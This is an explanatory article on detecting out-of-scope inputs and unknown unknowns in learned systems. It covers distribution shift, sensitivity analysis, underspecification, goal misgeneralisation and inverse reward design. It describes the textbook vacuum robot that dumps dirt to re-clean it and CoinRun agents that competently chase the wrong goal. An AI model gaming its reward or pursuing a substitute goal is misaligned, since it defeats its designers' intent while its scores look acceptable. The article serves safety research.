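# Detecting out-of-scope inputs and unknown unknowns in learned systems

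## What counts as out of scope, and why uncertainty does not reveal it

A learned system, such as an image classifier, a warehouse robot or a language model, is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Designers build each system for certain inputs, conditions and tasks, called its *intended scope*, but they cannot foresee everything it will encounter in use. Out-of-scope detection is the set of methods for recognising when a system has encountered something outside that scope, preferably before it acts. The hard cases involve features of the world that matter to the task but that nobody built into the system.

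Much of the work borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving a numerical score. The standard model is the Markov decision process, described in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017). At time $t$, the agent observes the state of the world $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, where the function $\pi$ is its *policy*. The world then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Often the system infers the reward from human ratings, demonstrations or a designer's partial description instead of using one written by hand, and the inferred reward is called a *learned utility*. A classifier is a one-step case, with the picture as the state and the label as the action.

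All of this assumes that the state includes everything relevant. *Context* is any feature of the surroundings or the task that can change which behaviour is right, whether or not the system represents it. If a delivery robot's state lists walls and people but has no entry for a wet floor, the equations are still mathematically correct, but they don't describe the building accurately.

### Assumptions and requirements

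In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. Its account of verification, or proof that a system meets a formal standard, helps state the problem clearly. A verification theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$".

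A verified agent can still go wrong in two ways. The assumptions $\phi$ may be false in the real world, or behaviour that satisfies $\psi$ may still be awful. The survey illustrates the second with a textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again indefinitely. The two failures can also combine, because a requirement may be harmless only while the assumptions hold. For example, the amount of dirt collected is a reasonable measure for a robot that cannot empty itself. No proof can rule out a bad requirement, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against.

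Usually nobody writes down $\phi$ for a learned system, and the training data stand in for it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described this as an implicit contract under which most such systems are only sure to perform well if the training and deployment distributions are identical, which is hard to check and rare in practice. When the distributions may differ, they wanted a model to perform well often, and to detect when it performs badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. One of their examples was an office-cleaning robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap.

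The robot's behaviour rests on the assumption, roughly, that nothing that needs cleaning is alive. No engineer stated this assumption, and the robot has no variable for it. A false assumption that the system cannot express is called an *unknown unknown*.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich calls the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly its *known unknowns*, such as a robot's position to within a few centimetres or a patient's disease given the symptoms. Unknown unknowns are the aspects that the computer's models leave out. He applies the same distinction to the history of artificial intelligence. By his dating, researchers from 1958 to 1984 mostly worked on fully known worlds such as chess, where uncertainty came only from unfinished computation. From about 1980 they took on problems like medical diagnosis, and probability theory became the main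 tool. Researchers using it name the uncertain variables, define a joint distribution over them, and condition on what they observe, which leaves out any variable that nobody named.

Dietterich gives two reasons not to build complete models. First, nobody can list every precondition of an action (the qualification problem) or every consequence (the ramification problem). For example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but it also needs a tail pipe with no potato in it. Second, completeness would be undesirable, because error grows roughly with the complexity of a model divided by the amount of training data. A designer who adds variables for potatoes, ice and pets needs more data or must accept worse performance on the ordinary job.

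It also helps to distinguish what the system cannot represent from what its designers do not know about. In the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes four nested spaces: the task, the part of the world that the system can represent, the part that its designers know about, and everything possible. Engineers may know about something and leave it out to keep the model small, or it may be new to everybody, as COVID once was in chest X-rays. A careful review before release might find the first kind of omission, but it cannot identify a disease that nobody knows about yet.

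In the same talk, Dietterich suggests that foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, can represent nearly everything their designers know about, though he warns that the models' knowledge may be unreliable. This is an informed judgement, but he offers no measurement to support it. Even if he is right, some things will still be new to everyone, and a model can represent something without using it where it matters.

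### Scope and distribution

Engineers of cars and aircraft try to write down the intended scope as an *operational design domain*. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trace the term to automotive safety. They cite the version used by EASA, the European aviation safety agency, which covers the operating conditions a component was designed for, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. Dario and colleagues point out that this is awkward for learned components, because people often use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify. For example, engineers can easily state a crosswind limit, but not the set of all camera images that should count as a runway in acceptable weather.

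An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Whether an input is OOD depends on how the training data was collected, whereas scope depends on what the designers or operators intend the system for. Dario and colleagues write that the two are unrelated in theory, but their diagram places the training distribution inside the design domain, because safety authorities recommend gathering data to represent a domain specified beforehand.

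Consider a phone app that names wild plants. Its makers trained it on walkers' summer photographs and mean it only for satisfying curiosity.

| | Resembles the training data | Differs from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the intended scope** | A daisy in a sunny meadow | The same daisy poking through snow, photographed by torchlight |
| **Outside the intended scope** | A sharp summer photograph of a wild berry, from someone deciding whether to eat it | A photograph of a skin rash |

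The berry is the worrying case. Its picture could have come from the training set, so a detector that compares pictures will let it through. The berry is out of scope because of how the app is being used, and the app has no input for that. The snowy daisy causes the opposite problem. A detector may well flag it even if the app would have named it correctly, and the user loses a service the makers meant to provide.

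The table does not record whether the system gets an input right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should detect the inputs a model gets wrong, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. A model may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones. In their experiments on popular datasets, ranking monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs did not identify the one that was best at catching errors.

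*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the same label for a different test, which checks whether a network's internal representation contains the features its output stage relies on. An image can look valid and produce a confident number even when the representation lacks those features. Detecting errors is closer to what an operator wants than detecting novelty, but an error detector would still miss the berry if the app named it correctly.

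### How the world can shift

Distributions change for ordinary reasons. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) mentions biased sampling, such as discarding illegible characters when assembling a handwriting dataset, and changing environments, such as when the climate changes and new renewable supply is added after a model of electricity demand is trained. For detection, the cause of the change matters less than what happens to the right answer. Here, $x$ denotes the input and $y$ the right answer.

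In *covariate shift*, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, the training pictures might show dogs on grass, while the new picture shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", and a good enough classifier would assign it.

*Semantic shift* occurs when a system meets kinds of things for which it has no correct answer available. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a classifier whose only labels are "dog" and "cat". Getting better at telling dogs from cats will not help. Their formal definition is wider and covers any change in $P(y \mid x)$, including old inputs whose right answer has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to new classes, and only that narrower sense guarantees that every available label is wrong.

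For agents, the way the world responds to actions can also change. In the notation above, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ differs from what it was in training. Dietterich's examples are a flat tyre and the loss of power steering. The same turn of the wheel now moves the car differently, but the road may look the same through the camera, in which case a detector that examines single frames cannot detect the change.

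Theorists like to assume covariate shift, in which $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same, because they can then estimate performance under the new conditions by weighting each training example by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. If snow scenes make up 1% of the training set and 20% of actual use, each counts twenty times. If a kind of scene never occurred in training, there is no example to reweight. Amodei and colleagues warn that the variance of this estimate becomes very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close. They also object that the assumption is untestable, since the right answers in the new setting are generally unavailable, and that a system that depends on it can fail silently.

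### Uncertain is not unknown

A system might detect out-of-scope inputs by flagging every input on which its predictions are uncertain. According to Li and colleagues, detection for deep networks began this way when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a classifier's confidence as a simple baseline, shortly after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016, and many refinements followed.

In *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), Boult, Cruz and colleagues explain that uncertainty is not a reliable sign of an unknown input, because a system need not be uncertain about inputs that are unknown to it. They say that the old remedy of adding a "garbage" class is also insufficient. One difficulty is that designers can fill such a class only with examples they thought of.

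A small calculation shows how confidence and novelty come apart. Suppose a classifier has two labels, "cat" and "dog", treats them as equally common, and weighs how well a picture fits each. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{cat} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{cat})}{p(x \mid \text{cat}) + p(x \mid \text{dog})}.$$

A blurry photograph of a real cat has a fit of 0.02 for both "cat" and "dog", so the classifier reports 50% for each. An aeroplane has a fit of 0.000019 for "cat" and 0.000001 for "dog", so the classifier reports "cat" at 95%. Only the tiny absolute fits indicated a problem, and dividing each fit by their sum removed that information. Real networks usually learn the percentages directly without computing the fits, but their outputs must also sum to 100% over the known labels.

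The 95% is therefore the probability that the picture shows a cat, given that it shows either a cat or a dog. That condition belongs to $\phi$, and the classifier has no output for "neither". An agent's estimate of its future reward is conditional in the same way. The delivery robot may be nearly certain of the best route across a floor even if it cannot represent whether the floor is wet.

Li and colleagues call the two quantities label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty, and they conclude that using a classifier trained only on familiar classes to detect foreign inputs is misconceived. Yet they also report that plain confidence scores remain among the best performers on standard benchmarks, so the two uncertainties are apparently often correlated. But the correlation depends on which foreign inputs the system receives, and a designer worried about unknown unknowns can't predict those.

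### Measuring a detector

Most detectors score how foreign each input is and flag every input above a threshold. For example, three ordinary inputs might score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two foreign inputs 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.4 flags both foreign inputs, for a *detection rate* of 100%, and one of the three ordinary inputs, for a *false-alarm rate* of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm but halves the detection rate.

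Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the *AUROC*, equals the probability that a random foreign input scores higher than a random ordinary one. The five inputs form six foreign-ordinary pairs, and the foreign input scores higher in five of them (the exception is a foreign input at 0.5 and an ordinary one at 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. In a 2024 talk, Dietterich reported AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.91 for one of the better scores on deep networks.

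A detector with figures in that range can still make too many mistakes to be useful. Dietterich's group at Oregon State University trained a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 categories to help monitor river health. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the system had to assign each of these to one of its 54 categories. When the researchers rejected low-confidence predictions, the equal error rate was above 20%. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than a fifth of the known insects and accepted more than a fifth of the out-of-scope items as known insects.

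The group also trained a separate anomaly detector on images of the letters A and B and tested it on the rest of the alphabet. It beat a confidence-based method, but to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the familiar ones. Both systems are old, and networks now learn much better representations, but reducing missed detections still means accepting more false alarms.

A better score would not help with the berry photograph, so detection is only one of three jobs. Before release, designers can test how much a policy's performance depends on context that it may lack. While the system runs, a monitor can flag unfamiliar inputs and surroundings. The system also needs a way to *opt out*, which means abstaining from a whole task, or leaving it partway, because it lies outside the intended scope. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought little work had been done on how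 an agent should respond once it finds itself out of distribution.

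## Testing how much a policy's performance depends on context

Engineers can run a trained policy under different conditions before release and measure how much its performance changes. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*. It treats the system as a black box, so it works on a learned policy as well as on a scientific simulation.

The context is a vector $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$, with one entry per variable, and $J(c)$ is the policy's average performance under those conditions. The policy stays fixed. Only the engineers need to know $c$, so the test can show that performance depends on a variable the policy doesn't receive as input.

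The engineers test the delivery robot that has no entry for a wet floor by varying the light and the floor and recording the share of deliveries that succeed.

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| **Day** | 95% | 90% |
| **Night** | 93% | 40% |

If the four conditions are equally common, the average is 79.5%. Perhaps glare from the puddles makes the robot slow down by day, while nothing slows it down at night.

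### Changing one variable at a time

The simplest test starts from normal conditions (day and dry), changes one variable, records the drop in success rate and changes the variable back. The policy succeeds 95% of the time in normal conditions, 93% at night on a dry floor and 90% by day on a wet floor. An engineer who adds the two losses would expect 88% success on a wet floor at night. The actual rate is 40%, which the test misses because it never changes both variables at once.

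Adding the losses is correct only if each variable has the same effect whatever the value of the other. Otherwise, the variables *interact*. Engineers still use the one-at-a-time test because it requires far fewer conditions. Ten variables with two settings each need 11 conditions, compared with 1,024 for every combination. The systematic review *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) counted the methods used in different fields. Of 18 papers from economics and finance, eight varied one factor at a time and five used a global method, which explores the whole range of the inputs. Yet 16 of the 18 models were nonlinear, so there was no reason to expect the effects to add up.

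The Morris method improves on this with little extra testing by repeating the one-at-a-time changes from several randomly chosen starting points. Starting from a dry floor at night, adding water lowers performance by 53 points instead of 5. The average loss is 29 points, but the gap between the two losses is more informative because it reveals the interaction. Averages can also hide an effect entirely if a variable helps in some conditions and hurts equally in others.

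The figures in the table are estimates. With 100 deliveries per condition, the 2-point loss from darkness is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points, but the 55-point loss is far larger than any plausible sampling error. A modest trial would therefore detect the bad condition, provided the robot was tested in it.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis, or the Sobol method, considers all the conditions together. It asks how much of the variation in performance each variable explains on its own:

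$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[J \mid c_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(J)}.$$

We compute the index for the floor by averaging success rates over the light. The means are 94% on dry floors and 65% on wet ones, each 14.5 points from the overall mean, so the numerator, which is the variance of these two means, is $0.145^2 \approx 0.021$. The denominator is the variance of all four success rates, about 0.052, which gives an index of 0.40. Averaging over the floor instead gives 92.5% by day and 66.5% by night, and an index of 0.32 for light. The remaining 0.28 is due to the interaction between floor and light.

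The total index, which adds a variable's interactions to its own share, helps engineers identify which variables they can safely ignore. It is 0.68 for the floor and 0.60 for light. A variable can matter even when its individual index is zero. If a machine worked only when exactly one of two switches was on, and the four settings were equally common, both individual indices would be zero and the interaction would account for all the variation in whether it worked.

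The indices also depend on how common each condition is. If night deliveries and wet floors each make up 10% of the robot's work, independently of each other, average success rises to about 94%, and the indices become 0.27 for the floor, 0.13 for light and 0.59 for the interaction. The total variance falls to about a seventeenth of its previous value. The robot still performs just as badly on wet nights, but they are rarer, so an operator who looks only at the average would see little wrong.

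### The smallest shift that breaks the system

Often nobody knows how common each condition will be after release. For such cases, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, suggest setting the worst acceptable average performance and then finding the smallest change in the mix of conditions that would reduce performance to that level.

They measure the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the original distribution of contexts and $Q$ is the new one, the problem is to minimise

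$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_c Q(c) \log \frac{Q(c)}{P(c)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_Q[J] \le J_{\min}.$$

The solution reweights each context according to how badly the policy does in it:

$$Q(c) \propto P(c)\, e^{-\lambda J(c)}.$$

(Namkoong and colleagues write the problem in terms of costs, so their exponent has a plus sign.) When $\lambda = 0$ the weights don't change, and raising $\lambda$ moves weight towards the conditions where the policy fails. The engineer only has to find the value of $\lambda$ at which the average reaches the floor.

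If the robot's four conditions start out equally common and the lowest acceptable success rate is 60%, the search stops at $\lambda \approx 3.0$. By then, the share of deliveries on wet floors at night has risen from 25% to about 62%, and each of the other conditions has fallen to between 12% and 14%. The KL divergence is about 0.30. A second robot that succeeded 80% of the time in every condition would have almost the same average as the first, but no mix of these four conditions could lower its success rate to 60%.

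Namkoong and colleagues argue that people find it easier to choose a tolerable loss than a plausible size of shift. They compare their measure to the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which became credible partly because only an unrealistically large hidden factor could explain the association away. Similarly, an operator can judge whether a site could realistically have 62% of its deliveries on wet floors at night. In one of their examples, two models that predict whether a person uses healthcare had nearly identical accuracy on fresh data from 2015, the year of their training data, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years.

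The answer is harder to estimate when the floor is far below normal performance, because the estimate then depends on the few worst cases in the data. Namkoong and colleagues prove that for distributions with long tails, no estimator can avoid this loss of precision.

An engineer may also want to rule out some shifts. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) looks for the worst shift in chosen variables while the distribution of the others stays fixed. If half the robot's floors are always wet and only the lighting can change, the worst case is that every delivery takes place at night. The success rate is then 66.5%, which is still above the minimum. *The s-value* (2021) applies the same reasoning to statistical findings by calculating the smallest shift that would change the sign of an estimated effect.

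Here too, reweighting cannot reach conditions that are missing from the data. If the data included no runs on a wet floor at night, the robot's reweighted average could never fall below 90%. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) partly relaxes this restriction by letting the analysis alter data points as well as reweight them. In one demonstration, the analysis searched for the nearest distribution that would raise a simple classifier's error rate from 1% to 30%. With reweighting switched off, it had to move many points a long way. The method suits classifiers because running one on an altered point takes almost no time or compute, whereas testing a robot would require somebody to run it in the altered conditions.

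### Equal scores, different models

These tests evaluate one trained policy, and their results may not carry over to another model trained in the same way, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training.

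Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. Yet in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. The modeller's forecast therefore depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

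D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. They then ran *stress tests*, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted how well it would do under stress. Larger networks pre-trained on far more data did better on average, but they also varied more under stress.

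A medical example is closer to the problem of missing context. The team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random initialisation. Performance varied more between copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies' predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on all the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

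Pixelation and the new camera change the whole test set at once. The researchers also used two other kinds of stress test. In a *stratified* test, they break the results down by subgroup, much as the robot's table does. In a *contrastive* test, they change one feature of an individual input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For instance, they had a language model rate how similar a sentence about a profession, such as "a doctor is walking", was to the same sentence about a woman and about a man. Across 100 versions of the model, the correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while scores on the main task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

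A stress test therefore certifies a particular trained model. If the manufacturer retrains the robot's policy with a new seed, the old table of results may no longer apply, even if the new policy has the same average score.

### Lost capability or the wrong goal

When $J$ falls, the policy may have lost the ability to do the task, or it may be competently doing something else. The classic experiment on this distinction used CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward.

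In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They had apparently learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal in new surroundings. The reward function was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the fault.

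The researchers counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, on levels like those used in training. They counted goal failures, in which the agent reached the end but missed the coin, on levels where the coin was placed randomly. Since an agent might also run into the coin by accident, they estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would collect it.

In training, the coin had always been next to a wall, so "go to the wall" would have worked as well as "go right". To test which the agent had learned, they then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. But the *critic*, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, gave its highest value just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The policy had learned to go right instead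 of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value approaching the wall.

This distinction affects what a low score means for safety. A delivery robot that gets stuck on a wet floor is a nuisance, but one that competently delivers parcels to the wrong place can do more damage the more capable it is. The robot's table would show 40% either way, so engineers need to record how each delivery failed.

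In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to guide agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, some on one target and some on two targets in succession, and then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The two results suggest that a designer cannot rely on a general rule to predict which feature an agent will learn as a substitute.

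However, the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, as in chess ratings. In 89.73% of the pairs held back for checking, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. A tester should therefore consider everything the agent was trained to seek at any stage. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, which could help testers decide where to look first. So far, the evidence comes only from toy mazes.

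### Giving the policy its context

If a test shows that performance depends on the floor, the obvious remedy is to give the policy information about the floor. *Contextual reinforcement learning* does this by making the context an explicit part of the problem. In *Contextual Intelligence*, Biedenkapp describes the standard formulation as a family of Markov decision processes that share the same states and actions, but each context $c$ has its own transition probabilities, rewards and distribution of starting states. A *context-oblivious* policy $\pi(s)$ receives only the state, while a *context-aware* policy $\pi(s, c)$ also receives the context.

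Biedenkapp gives a minimal example of why this can matter. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally common, a context-oblivious policy earns 0.5 on average whatever it does, so more training will not help. A context-aware policy earns 1 every time. Training both kinds of policy and comparing them therefore estimates how much reward is lost without the context, which sensitivity analysis alone does not provide. Without that estimate, it is unclear whether the robot's 40% is the best any policy could do on a wet floor in the dark or a failure that a single moisture sensor would fix.

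Most work in this field appends the context to the observations. Biedenkapp warns that this is not a complete solution, because it can change how training behaves and some algorithms handle it better than others. One alternative uses a second network to generate some of the policy's weights from the context. In another, the agent estimates the context from its recent history, for example from how far the wheels slip after each command. This approach has worked on real robots and needs no dedicated sensor, but the context must affect what the agent observes.

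Researchers have mostly studied physical quantities such as mass, friction and gravity as context. Biedenkapp wants them to include law, team roles and resources too. For example, a self-driving car leaving Germany has to obey a general speed limit that did not apply on the Autobahn, although the road may look the same on both sides of the border. He also separates context that the environment imposes, such as the weather, from context that the agent influences, such as its battery level. Engineers have to treat the second kind with care in a sensitivity test, because they can start a robot with a low battery, but the policy's own actions will then change the level during the run.

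### Context that nobody named

All these methods begin with a list of variables that somebody has to write. When the engineers measured the robot in four conditions, everything else stayed as it happened to be at the test site. If that building had no glass doors, the table doesn't show how the robot performs around them. The Sobol indices still add up to exactly 1 because they divide up only the variation that the engineers produced, so their sum is no evidence that the list is complete.

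Looking for unexplained failures within a condition is a partial safeguard against leaving a factor off the list. The robot fails 5% of the time by day on a dry floor. If most of those failures happen in one corridor, something about that corridor matters and is missing from the list. This check only works for factors that vary during the tests.

Designers can also randomise the environment broadly during training, so that fewer features stay constant by accident. The coin experiments provide some support for this. Goal misgeneralisation became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the game and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in it. But randomisation helps only with features that the level generator can vary. The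 original levels already had random layouts and difficulty, and the problem still occurred because the coin's position stayed the same.

A small amount of randomisation is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three maze games where an easy substitute goal usually led to the same behaviour as the real one. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was nearly always in the top-left corner. With ordinary randomisation, agents in two of the games kept learning the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third game, about 1% was enough. The wrong goal can persist because pursuing it loses so little reward. If a level is worth at most one point and only 1% of levels distinguish the two goals, an agent that always pursues the wrong one loses at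 most 0.01 points on average, which imperfect training may never correct.

They then tried automated generation, in which a second program searches for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. High regret identifies failures that a better policy would avoid, whereas searching for low scores could fill the training set with impossible levels. For example, if a locked door blocks the delivery robot's only route, the robot scores zero, but its regret is also zero because no policy could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimising the worst-case regret rules out goal misgeneralisation under any shift within the available set of levels, up to the accuracy of the training.

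In practice, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the cheese game when only 1% of levels distinguished the two goals. The best combination succeeded in every game at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to 0.001%, but it used exact knowledge of the best achievable score, which designers rarely have. With an estimated score, the most flexible generator did worse than plain randomisation in a game about keys and chests. The estimate came from the best score seen so far, and agents seldom happened to score well in the levels that distinguished the goals.

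Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the generator for training, but engineers could use the same search as a test and inspect the levels where a finished policy has the highest regret. This would automate the search for bad combinations such as night and wet, but only among levels the generator can produce. When no training level had the cheese away from the corner, the method could succeed only if someone had built the level-editing program so that it could move the cheese. The search also needs a reward function that remains correct in the strange levels it finds, which is doubtful when the designers are unsure what they intended.

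*CoinRun* (2023) reports a different remedy, in which an agent continues to learn on levels where the coin has been moved, but receives no reward there. The agent reportedly learned to collect the coin. The new levels don't need to be scored, but the agent still needs access to them, so this remedy helps only once the unfamiliar context has appeared.

A checklist can at least make the list of variables less haphazard. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of an agent's interaction into five parts that can change. For the delivery robot, these are where it starts, its sensor readings, how its motors carry out the chosen action, how the world responds, and how the reward is calculated. A wet floor changes how the world responds, darkness changes the sensor readings, and a worn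 motor would change how the robot carries out its actions.

Wibowo and colleagues applied the checklist to a selection of published studies and found that none had tested a change in the sensors or in the execution of actions. In their own experiments with three common learning algorithms in a small grid world, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which part had changed. They conclude that any claim of robustness should state which changes the researchers tested. Considering all five parts still does not cover every possible change, because each part can change in countless ways. For example, "how the world responds" includes both wet floors and glass doors. It remains an open problem to work out from an agent's experience which part has changed when nobody changed it on purpose.

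## Inferring what the designer left out of the goal

The scores in a sensitivity test come from a reward function, so they omit anything the designers left out of that function. If the function has no penalty for soaking a parcel, the delivery robot can drive through a puddle, arrive on time and still count as a success. To detect such an omission, the robot would need a way to tell which parts of its reward function the designers had reason to get right.

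*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a problem of statistical inference. The paper calls the reward function that a designer writes a *proxy reward*, because it may differ from the true reward, which describes what the designer wants. Designers usually adjust the proxy until the robot behaves well in the training environment. The finished proxy is therefore good evidence about what they want in that environment, but weak evidence about anything the environment lacked.

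"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she doesn't think to penalise lava, which the robot later encounters.

### The proxy as evidence

Each route $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and its reward is the weighted sum $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in Alice's proxy, $w^*$ the true weights and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in training:

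$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top} \phi(\xi)\right]\right).$$

The expectation is over the routes that a robot optimising the proxy would take in the training environment. The number $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. She picks a proxy at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always picks the best one when $\beta$ is large.

Suppose Alice can choose between two proxies. The first penalises grass, so the robot takes a dirt path and loses 6 points for travel. The second ignores grass, so the robot crosses one square of it and loses only 4 points for travel. If the true penalty for a square of grass is 5 points, the true rewards are −6 and −9, and for $\beta = 1$ Alice would choose the first proxy 95% of the time. If grass doesn't matter, the true rewards are −6 and −4, and she would choose the first proxy only 12% of the time. A robot that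 starts with even odds and receives the first proxy should become 89% confident that grass matters.

In general, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability of each set of true weights after taking the proxy into account:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature list of the routes the proxy produces in training, $P(w^*)$ is the prior, and $\tilde Z$ sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. Since no route in training crosses lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for all of these proxies. Changing the true weight on lava therefore changes neither the numerator nor $\tilde Z$. As long as the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. Even if the proxy's weight on lava is zero,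 that is not evidence about what Alice wants.

Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly is usually impossible, because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second borrows from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers the reward from it.

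### Planning for the worst case

Suppose the prior for lava gives equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and +1. A short route to the target has a penalty of 4 and crosses one square of lava, while a detour has a penalty of 8 and avoids the lava.

| Weight on lava used for planning | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: 0 | −4 | −8 | Short route |
| Posterior mean: −3 | −7 | −8 | Short route |
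| Worst case: −10 | −14 | −8 | Detour |

The robot that plans with the posterior mean drives into lava even though it is uncertain about lava's reward. Maximising expected reward over several possible reward functions gives the same plan as treating their average as the true one, so the uncertainty by itself doesn't affect the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across reward weights sampled from the posterior.

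This protection depends on the prior. If the worst value in it were −3, the short route would score −7 and the robot would cross the lava. Caution can also lower the robot's score. If the red squares were really worth +1, the short route would have earned −3, which is 5 points more than the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that plans this way would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

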